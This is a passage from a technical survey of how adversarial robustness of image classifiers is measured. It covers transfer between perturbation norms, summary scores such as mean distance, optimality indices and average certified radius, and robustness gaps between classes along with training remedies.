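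The robustness gained from ℓ∞ adversarial training hardly carries over to ℓ1. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, an attacker can change 24 values by 0.5 each, whereas ℓ∞ training at 8/255 never exposes a network to a change of more than 0.031 in any value. The tiny MNIST networks of Carlini and colleagues also showed little gain in ℓ1. Over all 90 cases, the smallest ℓ1 distances found averaged 7.5 on the standard network and 8.1 on the adversarially trained one, a gain of 8%, compared with more than 200% in ℓ∞. This is weak evidence, however, because Reluplex finished only six of the ℓ1 cases on the standard network.

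Better ℓ∞ training has not closed the gap between norms. The two models with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy in the pool both reach 67.8%, about 17 points above the Engstrom model, but only 10.3% and 11.3% under ℓ1 attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in ℓ∞ in 2024 with a larger training effort, but accuracy in one norm does not show how robust a model is in the others.

How well robustness carries over also depends on the budgets. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues' ℓ∞ model has 32.2% accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 but 4.3% at the usual ℓ2 budget of 3.0. This ℓ2 test is harsher than the one on CIFAR-10, where robustness appears to transfer much better. On ImageNet, the ℓ2 budget is about half the length of the longest perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget, while on CIFAR-10 it is less than a third.

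Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that, for some data, no training method can give good robustness to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations. They used a statistical model much like that of Tsipras and colleagues. In the earlier example, one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features have a mean of 0.03 towards the label. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature to 0.03 against the label, while an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature between +1 and −1.

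When the ℓ∞ attacker alters an input with the label +1, the strong feature is still usually +1, but the weak features now lean towards −1. When the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input with the label −1, the result has exactly the same distribution. A classifier cannot tell these inputs apart, so an answer that is correct under one attack is wrong under the other. The same holds with the labels reversed. The classifier's two robust accuracies therefore add up to at most 100%, which is no better than always answering +1 and being right half the time under each attack.

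The two classifiers from the earlier example are opposite extremes of this trade-off. The one that averages the weak features has a typical ℓ1 distance of 300 and 99.9% accuracy under the ℓ1 attack, but 0.1% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. The one that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 0% under the ℓ1 attack.

The theorem applies to artificial data, with budgets chosen to match the data's features, so it sets no limit for photographs. In practice, a model can be trained on several norms together, for example by attacking each training picture in every norm and using the perturbation with the highest loss. The CIFAR-10 model trained on all three norms has at least 35.5% accuracy in each, while the Engstrom models fall to 4.7% and 26.2% in their weakest norms.

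But the model trained only in ℓ1 and Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's ℓ2 model each equal or beat the three-norm model in every column of the table. The ℓ2 model's weakest result is 43.1%. These models come from different research groups with different training recipes, so the effect of the norm can't be separated from the effect of the recipe. A fair test would train the same architecture on the same data, once in each norm and once in all three together.

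## Turning distances into a robustness score

A minimum-norm attack gives one distance per picture, so an evaluator who wants to compare models has to summarise hundreds or thousands of distances. The choice of summary can decide which model looks more robust. Suppose an attack finds these ℓ2 distances for two models on the same five pictures, all of which both models classify correctly:

| | Model A | Model B |
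|---|---|---|
| Distances, pictures 1 to 5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 1.9 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 | 100% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 1.0 | 0% | 40% |

Model B is more robust by the mean and at a budget of 1.0, model A is more robust at a budget of 0.3, and the medians are equal.

### Mean and median

The score in the DeepFool paper is a mean, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first divide the length of each perturbation by the length of its picture:

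$$\hat\rho_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\|\hat r(x_i)\|_2}{\|x_i\|_2}$$

Here r̂(x) is the perturbation that DeepFool finds. Dividing by a picture's length makes pictures of different sizes easier to compare. A perturbation that changes every value by 1% scores 0.01 whether the picture has 3,072 values or 150,528. But dark pictures get more weight, because their small values give them a small length. If the five pictures in the example have lengths of 10, 10, 20, 40 and 40, model A scores 0.0315 and model B scores 0.0275. Model A now scores higher because model B's largest distances are on the brightest pictures.

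Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, recommend the plain mean. They argue that accuracy at one budget does not distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. A classifier that withstands perturbations only up to just below the budget on every picture scores 0%, the same as one with no robustness. In the example, model A scores 0% at a budget of 1.0, as would a model with a distance of 0.01 on every picture.

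The mean can mislead because a few large distances can outweigh many small ones. If model B's largest distance were 0.8 instead of 1.9, its mean would be 0.58, just below model A's. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every picture the same label has an infinite mean. No perturbation can change its prediction, so its distance is infinite for pictures of that class and zero for all others, which it already misclassifies. With ten equally common classes, its median is zero and its robust accuracy is 10% at every budget.

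The median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. It doesn't depend on how far the other distances lie above or below it. If Model B's 1.9 were 19, or its 0.1 and 0.2 were both 0.59, its median would still be 0.6. The median is therefore resistant to extreme values, but a model can have a high median and still fail under tiny perturbations on almost half of the pictures.

### Accuracy at one budget

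Robust accuracy at one budget depends only on whether each distance exceeds the budget. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) supplement adversarial frequency, the share of inputs whose distance is at most the budget, with adversarial severity, the mean distance among those inputs. A smaller severity is worse because it means smaller perturbations cause the failures. At a budget of 0.65, models A and B both have a frequency of 60%, but the severity is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B.

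The frequency and severity values don't always improve together. Bastani and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and tested it with an ℓ∞ budget of 20/255. The frequency hardly changed, from 61.5% to 59.6%, while the severity value rose from 2.82 to 3.88 steps of 1/255. On MNIST, two rounds of fine-tuning reduced the frequency from 7.15% to 5.03%, but the severity value fell from 12.4 to 11.7 steps, which looks worse.

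Severity can get worse even when no picture becomes easier to attack. If model A's third distance rises from 0.6 to 0.7, that picture no longer counts as a failure at a budget of 0.65. The remaining failures are at 0.4 and 0.5, so the mean distance falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Severity is therefore most useful for comparing models with similar frequencies, which is how Bastani and colleagues suggest using it.

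The order of real models also changes with the budget. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. The table gives their robust accuracies. "Provable bound" means training on a proven upper limit for the worst-case loss. The margin methods add a term to the loss that pushes the boundary away.

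| ℓ∞ budget | Standard | Adversarial | Provable bound | Margin + adversarial | Margin in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network is the most robust of the five at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255, where only the standard network does worse. Researchers commonly use budgets of this size on CIFAR-10, so they could support any of these rankings by their choice of budget.

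Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there is a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second. The proof uses artificial data, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice. They also surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 reported robustness at only one budget.

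A training method may also be fitted to a single budget, moving the boundary just beyond it for many pictures. This raises robust accuracy at that budget but adds little at larger ones. Risse and colleagues found a possible sign of this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the curve of robust accuracy against budget changed slope at about the training budget.

### The curve and the area under it

Plotting accuracy against the budget avoids having to choose a single budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed such curves, but with the share of failures on the vertical axis instead of accuracy. In the example, model A's curve is higher between budgets of 0.1 and 0.5, the two curves coincide from 0.5 to 0.7, and model B's is higher from 0.7 to 1.9.

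The area under the robustness–perturbation curve equals the mean distance, provided misclassified pictures count as zero. Each picture adds 1/n to the height of the curve from a budget of zero up to its own distance, and nothing beyond:

$$\int_0^\infty\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^\infty\mathbb 1[r(x_i)>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r(x_i)$$

Model B's curve has a height of 1 up to a distance of 0.1, then 0.8 up to 0.2, 0.6 up to 0.6, 0.4 up to 1.2 and 0.2 up to 1.9. The areas under these five steps are 0.10, 0.08, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.14, which add up to the mean distance, 0.80. The same calculation for model A gives 0.60.

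Leaving out misclassified pictures, instead of counting their distance as 0, can make a worse model appear more robust. Suppose model B misclassifies the first picture, so that picture's distance is 0 instead of 0.1. The area falls to 0.78, as it should for a worse model. If the evaluator leaves the picture out, the mean of the other four distances is 0.975. Göpfert and colleagues also define a "margin curve", which counts any change of the predicted label as a failure, whether or not the label was correct. The area above that curve is the mean distance to a change of label.

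When an evaluator computes the area only up to a maximum budget, the choice of budget can again change the models' ranking. Up to a budget of 1.0, the area is 0.60 for model A and 0.58 for model B, because model B's distances of 1.2 and 1.9 each count as only 1.0.

The distance between classes in a dataset helps identify budgets that are too large. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between pictures of different classes was 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. If two pictures with different labels are 0.07 apart, their midpoint is 0.035 from each, and a classifier can give it only one label. At least one of the pictures therefore has a minimal perturbation size of 0.035 or less, about 9/255. A budget of 0.3, which is common on MNIST, makes little sense for the traffic signs.

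Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024), replace right and wrong answers with confidence. For each picture, they search for the perturbation within each budget that most reduces the probability p of the correct class, and convert p to a scale on which 1 is certainty and 0 is the probability from guessing:

$$\max\left(0,\ 1+\frac{\log p}{\log m}\right)$$

Here m is the number of classes. With ten classes, p = 0.5 gives a score of 0.70 and p = 0.1 gives 0. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under the curve of this score against perturbation size. It can distinguish between weak defences, such as JPEG compression, whose robust accuracies are all close to zero.

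The hypervolume depends on confidence as well as distance. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the hypervolume but leaves every minimal perturbation size the same. For an extremely confident network, the confidence score stays near 1 up to the decision boundary and drops to 0 just beyond it, so the hypervolume is close to the ordinary distance. For a less confident network with the same boundary, it can be quite different. Compression can also make gradient-based attacks less effective, so a higher hypervolume with compression may only reflect a weaker attack.

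### The optimality indices

The most extensive comparison of curves so far is the July 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues. They tested 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 pictures each in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They ran three to six minimum-norm attacks, depending on the norm, and added random restarts and targeted runs where an attack allowed them. For each model and picture, they kept the smallest distance any run found. The curve built from these distances is the model's attack frontier, the lowest estimate of robust accuracy that the attacks together can give.

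To score a single attack against this frontier, they use the measure that Cinà and colleagues introduced in AttackBench, under the name Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

$$\text{AOI}=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-S_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-S_*}$$

S_a is the area under attack a's curve and S_* is the area under the frontier, both measured up to ε_min, the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. An attack that never succeeded on a correctly classified picture would leave an area of ρ(0)·ε_min, where ρ(0) is the clean accuracy. The index is therefore 0 for such an attack and 1 for an attack that matches the frontier on every picture.

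Suppose the distances in the example are the frontiers for models A and B. For model A, ε_min is 0.8 and the frontier's area is 0.60. An attack that finds 0.8 instead of 0.7 on the fourth picture leaves an area of 0.62, so its index is (0.8 − 0.62)/(0.8 − 0.60) = 0.90. An attack on model B that finds 0.7 instead of 0.6 on the third picture has an index of (1.9 − 0.82)/(1.9 − 0.80) = 0.98. The same excess of 0.1 lowers the index by 0.10 on model A and by 0.02 on model B. A high index is therefore weaker evidence of accurate distances when a model's distances are widely spread.

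Scionis and colleagues used the AOI to build the attack combinations described earlier. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average AOI most per added query, until it has used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture. At 12,000 queries, the combination's AOI matched or beat AutoAttack's on all 13 test models in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. Each AutoAttack run gives accuracy at only one perturbation budget, so they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines.

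For ranking defences, they reverse the construction. The defence frontier takes, for each picture, the largest of the distances measured on the different models. It describes an imaginary model that is as robust on every picture as the best real model for that picture. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model f is

$$\text{DOI}(f)=\frac{S_f}{S_{\text{def}}},$$

the area under the model's curve divided by the area under the defence frontier. In a pool containing only models A and B, the frontier distances are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.9, with a mean of 0.92. Model A has a DOI of 0.6/0.92 = 65%, and model B has 0.8/0.92 = 87%.

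Both areas extend to the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero. No model has a larger distance than that on any picture, so each area equals the full mean distance. The DOI therefore ranks models exactly as the mean distance does when misclassified pictures count as zero, and a few large distances can dominate it, as they can the mean.

The highest DOI on CIFAR-10 is 87.7% in ℓ∞, 82.0% in ℓ2, 81.9% in ℓ1 and 72.2% in ℓ0, each for a model trained in that norm. Even the best ℓ∞ model's mean distance is thus about 12% below what the pool achieves image by image. The table shows three pairs of models that the DOI and AutoAttack at the usual budget rank in different orders.

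| Test | Model | Robust accuracy | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Maini, trained in three norms | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Wang, trained in ℓ∞ | 71.1% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Gowal, better of two | 66.5% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Cui | 67.8% | 83.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Singh, best of three | 53.8% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Rodríguez-Muñoz | 53.9% | 75.0% |

In ℓ2, Maini's model has the slightly larger mean distance, even though it is 12 points less accurate at the usual budget. The two ImageNet models have almost the same accuracy at 4/255 but differ by 9 points in DOI.

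Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack's robust accuracy at ten budgets per norm. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five ranks as the budget varied. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all 10 moved by at least two. Some of these moves probably reflect small differences in accuracy. At the usual ℓ2 budget, five CIFAR-10 models lie between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a change of under two points can move a model several places. The 12-point gap between Maini's and Wang's models is too large to dismiss this way.

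The DOI ranking was nearly the same whether Scionis and colleagues used 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. They acknowledge several limits:

- **Dependence on the pool.** A stronger attack can lower any model's distances, and a more robust model can raise the defence frontier. If a new model reached 3.0 on the fifth picture in the example, model A's DOI would fall from 65% to 53% and model B's from 87% to 70%. Their order would stay the same, because both areas are divided by the same number. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed reference pool so that later scores remain comparable.
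- **Preparation cost.** Building the combinations requires running every attack in the pool on the reference models, which the query limits don't include.
- **Gradient-based attacks only.** A defence that masks its gradients can get a DOI that is too high.

The area under the curve is an average over all budgets, so it doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small perturbations or large ones. Users should also look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose.

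### The case for a fixed budget

Most researchers still report robust accuracy at a fixed budget, with good reason. Siedel and colleagues prefer the mean distance but grant that results are easy to compare when the attack and the budget are fixed. A robust accuracy of 60% under AutoAttack at 8/255 means the same thing in every paper, and unlike a DOI, it doesn't change when someone publishes a better model.

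Another reason is that curves for large models and datasets take a great deal of computation, as Risse and colleagues concede. A fixed-budget evaluation can stop working on a picture as soon as one attack succeeds, so testing fragile models takes very little computation. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used fewer than 200 queries per picture on some models with 0% robust accuracy, but up to 7,566 on robust ones.

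This advantage has shrunk for robust models. On Wang's CIFAR-10 model in ℓ∞, AutoAttack used 6,691 queries per image and measured 67.8% robust accuracy at 8/255. The combination measured the same accuracy with 4,000 queries and also produced the whole curve.

The best argument for a fixed budget is that it defines a threat. If a designer has good reason to believe that attackers cannot exceed 0.3, model A is the better choice. Model B withstands a perturbation of almost 1.9 on one picture, which raises its mean but adds no protection the designer needs. But the usual budgets are conventions, and Risse and colleagues found no published reasons for the common choices. Without a reason to prefer 8/255, the rankings at 4/255 and 12/255 matter too, and the ranking at 8/255 is weak evidence of what they are. Publishing the whole curve with the chosen budget marked lets readers compare the models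 at that budget and see whether the ranking depends on it.

### Average certified radius

Research on randomized smoothing uses a similar mean, the average certified radius over the test pictures. A picture's certified radius is the distance within which the prediction provably cannot change (with high probability), and misclassified pictures count as zero. The average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of pictures that are classified correctly and have a certified radius at least that large.

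Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using this metric. They prove that a classifier that always predicts the same class can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius, given enough noisy samples per picture. Every noisy copy gets the same label, so each additional sample raises the radius that the test can certify.

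The example uses two equally common classes, noise with σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence. One classifier always predicts the same class. The other gives the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies of each picture, so it classifies every picture correctly.

| Noisy samples per picture | Always the same class | Correct on 90% of noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
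| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of samples grows, and above 200 samples the constant classifier always has the higher average. At the usual 100,000 samples, the constant classifier's average is about 1.9. The useful classifier's average can never exceed 1.28, the certified radius for a probability of exactly 0.9.

The cause is the formula for the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. The radius rises very steeply as p approaches 1. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.76 to the radius. If fewer than half of a picture's noisy copies get the correct label, the picture adds nothing to the average, so a small improvement on it usually doesn't raise the average. Researchers who want a higher average therefore have an incentive to design training methods that concentrate on easy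 pictures.

Sun and colleagues tested this by changing ordinary Gaussian training, in which the network learns from pictures with random noise added. Their version makes three changes:

1. After a warm-up period, it discards the training pictures on which the network is still often wrong under noise.
2. It shows the network pictures with a large estimated radius more often.
3. For pictures that the network already classifies correctly under noise, it searches for noise of the same length that causes an error, and trains on that.

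On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, these changes raised the average certified radius from 0.486 to 0.564, the highest of the seven methods they compared, while clean accuracy fell from 81.3% to 76.6%. These are the certified accuracies for two noise levels:

| Training | Average radius | At radius 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | 0.486 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 32.4% |
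| Modified, σ = 0.25 | 0.564 | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 48.3% |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.0 | 0.534 | 51.5% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 29.4% |
| Modified, σ = 1.0 | 0.844 | 42.0% | 39.4% | 36.5% | 33.9% |

The results at σ = 0.25 are weaker evidence against the measure than they first appear. Certified accuracy rose at every radius in the table except zero, so the higher average reflects a real gain in robustness. Discarding hard pictures did not cause the drop in clean accuracy, since that step alone left clean accuracy at 81.2% while raising the average to 0.515. The search for harmful noise alone lowered clean accuracy to 76.7%.

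The case is stronger at σ = 1.0, where the average rose by more than half although clean accuracy fell by 9.5 points and the model did no better at any radius up to 0.5. Almost all of the gain came from larger radii, such as 2.5, where certified accuracy rose from 2.3% to 16.1%. Whether that is an improvement depends on which perturbation sizes matter, and the average alone does not show this trade-off. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high average but never learns to recognise some difficult faces.

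Sun and colleagues also found that the average certified radius had influenced research in the field. Of ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed the best results with a customised model, seven based the claim on this measure, even though their methods were not better at every radius. Sun and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that these methods made real progress at large radii.

Instead, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. When the number of samples varies between studies, they recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test pictures. If one model has at least as many pictures as the other with p above every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it is at least as robust whatever the number of samples. If the distributions cross, neither model is better for every purpose, as with models A and B.

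Researchers still use averages. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses how much the average certified radius falls when an evaluator takes fewer noisy samples. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) extends certification to models that predict a number, and reports the average certified radius alongside the prediction error. For a model that estimates age from photographs, more smoothing noise increased the average certified radius but made the estimates less accurate.

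## Differences between classes

An average over all test pictures can hide a class that is much easier to attack than the others. To find such classes, *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) draws a separate robustness–perturbation curve for each class. At each distance τ, the curve shows the share of the class's pictures that the model classifies correctly and that lie farther than τ from the decision boundary.

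Suppose five cat pictures have distances of 0 (misclassified), 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and five truck pictures have distances of 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Clean accuracy is 80% for both classes. At a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy is 40% for cats and 80% for trucks. The areas under the curves, which equal the mean distances, are 0.2 and 0.5, so the area for cats is 60% smaller. Nanda and colleagues use this relative difference as their score, but compare each class with all the other pictures.

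The same curves work for any group of pictures. Nanda and colleagues trained five common networks, without adversarial training, to predict age from face photographs in a dataset called UTKFace. In all five, pictures labelled "black" tended to be closer to the decision boundary than the rest, as did pictures of people aged 40 to 60. (They add that predicting age from a face is a flawed task to begin with.)

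The estimates behind such comparisons are only moderately reliable. Nanda and colleagues checked them against exact distances, which they could compute only for a linear model. Across 151 groups from five datasets, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack each correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases (83%). Randomized smoothing was correct in 101 cases (67%), while guessing would be correct in about half.

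### Distances from each class to the others

Targeted attacks measure the distance to each wrong class separately. The table gives made-up distances for one picture from each of four classes.

| Picture | To cat | To dog | To truck | To ship | Smallest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Dog | 0.4 | – | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Truck | 1.2 | 1.3 | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
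| Ship | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | – | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The untargeted distance is the smallest entry in a row. The cat picture has the smallest untargeted distance of the four pictures, although its average distance to the other classes is larger than the truck's or the ship's. Its untargeted distance is small only because it is close to "dog". Without a dog class, that distance would be 1.5, the largest among the remaining three pictures.

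A single picture's untargeted distance is the smallest of its targeted distances, but this rule doesn't hold for class averages. Suppose one cat picture is 0.2 from "dog" and 0.6 from "deer", and another is 0.6 from "dog" and 0.2 from "deer". The average distance to each class is 0.4, but the average untargeted distance is 0.2. A table of average targeted distances can therefore make a class look more robust than it is.

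### Gaps in robust accuracy

Most measurements of class differences use robust accuracy at one perturbation budget instead of distances. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) trained models adversarially on six datasets. The gap in robust accuracy between the most and least robust classes reached 40 to 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and up to 80 points on ImageNet. Even on MNIST, where overall robust accuracy was above 95%, the gap was 6 points.

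On CIFAR-10, a model trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues had an overall robust accuracy of 52.1% under PGD. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 72% for the four vehicle classes and from 36% to 40% for birds, deer and dogs, and was 25.3% for cats. Tian and colleagues repeated the test with four training methods and five attacks. In all 20 combinations, cats were the least robust class and automobiles the most robust.

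A weak attack can make the gap between classes look smaller than it is. Tian and colleagues built a version of PGD that rescales the model's confidence before computing the loss. Against one adversarially trained model, it lowered overall robust accuracy from 58.2% to 54.3%. Robust accuracy fell from 35.4% to 26.3% for cats but only from 78.0% to 77.1% for automobiles, so the measured gap between these two classes grew from 43 to 51 points.

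### Near neighbours

Under attack, models mostly confuse similar classes. In tests by Tian and colleagues, models mistook cats for dogs and sixes for eights, but almost never mistook a dog for a truck. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the presence of similar classes makes a class less robust. They adversarially trained two models on five classes each, using the same cat pictures in both. Cats were the least robust class when the other four classes were animals and the most robust when the other four were not.

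They then paired birds with deer, horses or trucks in separate two-class models. The farther the other class was from birds, the better the model did on birds and the smaller the gap between the two classes. Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, robust accuracy also rose with a class's average distance to the other classes, but showed no clear relation to how much the pictures within the class varied. These distances are between the trained model's representations of the classes, so they are not perturbation sizes. The experiment that gave cats different neighbours is better evidence, because the cats stayed the same.

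### Whether adversarial training widens the gaps

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang et al., 2020) compared standard and adversarially trained networks class by class. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet each did badly on much the same classes after both kinds of training, but the differences between classes were larger after adversarial training. Changing the architecture or the optimiser hardly altered which CIFAR-10 classes had low accuracy. Benz and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to the data, and suggest that networks do badly on a class when another class has very similar features.

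Robust accuracy at a fixed budget is a poor test of whether adversarial training widens the gaps between classes. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), a standard CIFAR-10 model has close to 0% robust accuracy in every class, so there is almost no gap before adversarial training. Suppose a standard model's ℓ∞ distances to the decision boundary are 0.003 for every cat and 0.006 for every truck, and adversarial training multiplies both by eight, to 0.024 and 0.048. The gap in robust accuracy at this budget then grows from 0 to 100 percentage points, even though trucks are twice as far from the boundary as cats both before and after training.

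Clean accuracy is a fairer test, and a model from Lee and colleagues' theory shows how the gap in clean accuracy between classes can widen. They prove that, for two normally distributed classes, the gap in error rates grows as the classes move closer together, and that an attack has the same effect as moving them closer. For example, suppose each picture is a single number, and an attacker can shift any number by 1. An easy class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a hard class has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The table compares the boundary that minimizes errors on unmodified numbers with the one that minimizes errors under attack.

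| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the boundary | 2.22 | 2.66 |
| Clean error, easy class | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Clean error, hard class | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Error under attack, easy class | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Error under attack, hard class | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| Median distance, easy class | 2.22 | 2.66 |
| Median distance, hard class | 3.78 | 3.34 |

Adversarial training lowers the total error under attack by moving the boundary towards the hard class. The easy class is packed tightly, so a small move prevents errors on many of its members and causes errors on fewer members of the hard class. The gap in clean error between the two classes grows from under 2 points to over 4, and the hard class even becomes less robust than it was under standard training.

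The pattern is reversed for distances. The hard class has the larger median distance under both kinds of training, and the difference between the medians shrinks from 1.56 to 0.68. A class can thus have a large typical distance and still fail often, because its members are spread widely. Whether adversarial training widens the gaps therefore depends on whether they are measured in distance, clean accuracy or robust accuracy.

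Among adversarially trained models, the comparison between classes also depends on whether the gap is measured in absolute or relative terms. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored 17 robust CIFAR-10 models class by class. The cat class scored lowest in 13 models and the dog class in the other four. Models with higher average scores tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a tension between robustness and fairness.

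However, their own figures show less relative inequality in the models with higher average scores. They also report a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average score and is 0 when all classes score the same. The gap averages 0.36 in the five models with the highest average scores and only 0.16 in the five with the lowest, but the Gini coefficient averages 0.13 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. The weakest class is therefore usually closer to the average, in relative terms, in the higher-scoring models.

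Each picture's score is about 1.25 times the difference in confidence between the correct class and the strongest wrong class, so it is not itself a distance. Shah and colleagues describe it as a certified lower limit on the ℓ2 distance. But with softmax confidences, multiplying the logits by a large enough constant gives nearly every correctly classified picture a score of about 1.25 without moving the decision boundary. Attacks on standard CIFAR-10 models find distances of around 0.1, so after this scaling the score cannot be a lower limit for the network itself.

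### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies make training pay more attention to weak classes. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, propose CODAT, which replaces the average adversarial loss with

$$\text{mean of the class losses}+\sqrt{\eta\times\text{variance of the class losses}}.$$

This is equivalent to giving each class a weight that grows with its loss, where η limits how far the weights can move from being equal. For example, if four classes have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 2 and η = 0.25, the weight of the last class rises from 25% to 47%, and the others fall to 18% each. The objective rises from 1.25 to 1.47, and improving the weakest class lowers it more than it would with equal weights.

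Lee and colleagues' method, DAFA, takes weight from a weak class's neighbours instead of from all the stronger classes. Suppose the model gives cat pictures an average probability of 0.20 for "dog" and 0.03 for "truck", and gives the correct label an average probability of 0.5 on dog pictures and 0.8 on truck pictures. If cats are the weakest class, they gain 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 from dogs and 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024 from trucks. Their weight rises from 1 to 1.124, which multiplies both their loss and their training budget. A budget of 8/255 becomes about 9/255 for cats, while the dogs' budget shrinks. The larger budget pushes the boundary away from cats and towards dogs.

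This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' MMA training, which gives images near the boundary a smaller budget. But DAFA's changes are modest and start only after 70 epochs of ordinary adversarial training. The budgets also contribute less than the loss weights. On CIFAR-10, class-specific budgets alone raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 21.3% to 23.6%, loss weights alone raised it to 28.1%, and both together to 30.5%.

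Each study compared its own method with earlier ones on a ResNet-18. The baselines include TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the model's output probabilities. FRL, BAT, WAT and CFA are earlier remedies that adjust the training of individual classes. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all classes and for the worst class. The two studies used different attacks, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

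| Method | Average (Lee) | Worst class (Lee) | Average (Zhi) | Worst class (Zhi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | – | – | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 21.3% | 49.5% | 24.5% |
| FRL | 44.7% | 25.8% | 46.1% | 26.4% |
| BAT | 45.9% | 17.8% | 44.9% | 21.9% |
| WAT | 46.3% | 28.6% | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| CFA | 50.8% | 27.6% | – | – |
| DAFA | 49.1% | 30.5% | – | – |
| CODAT | – | – | 46.6% | 32.3% |

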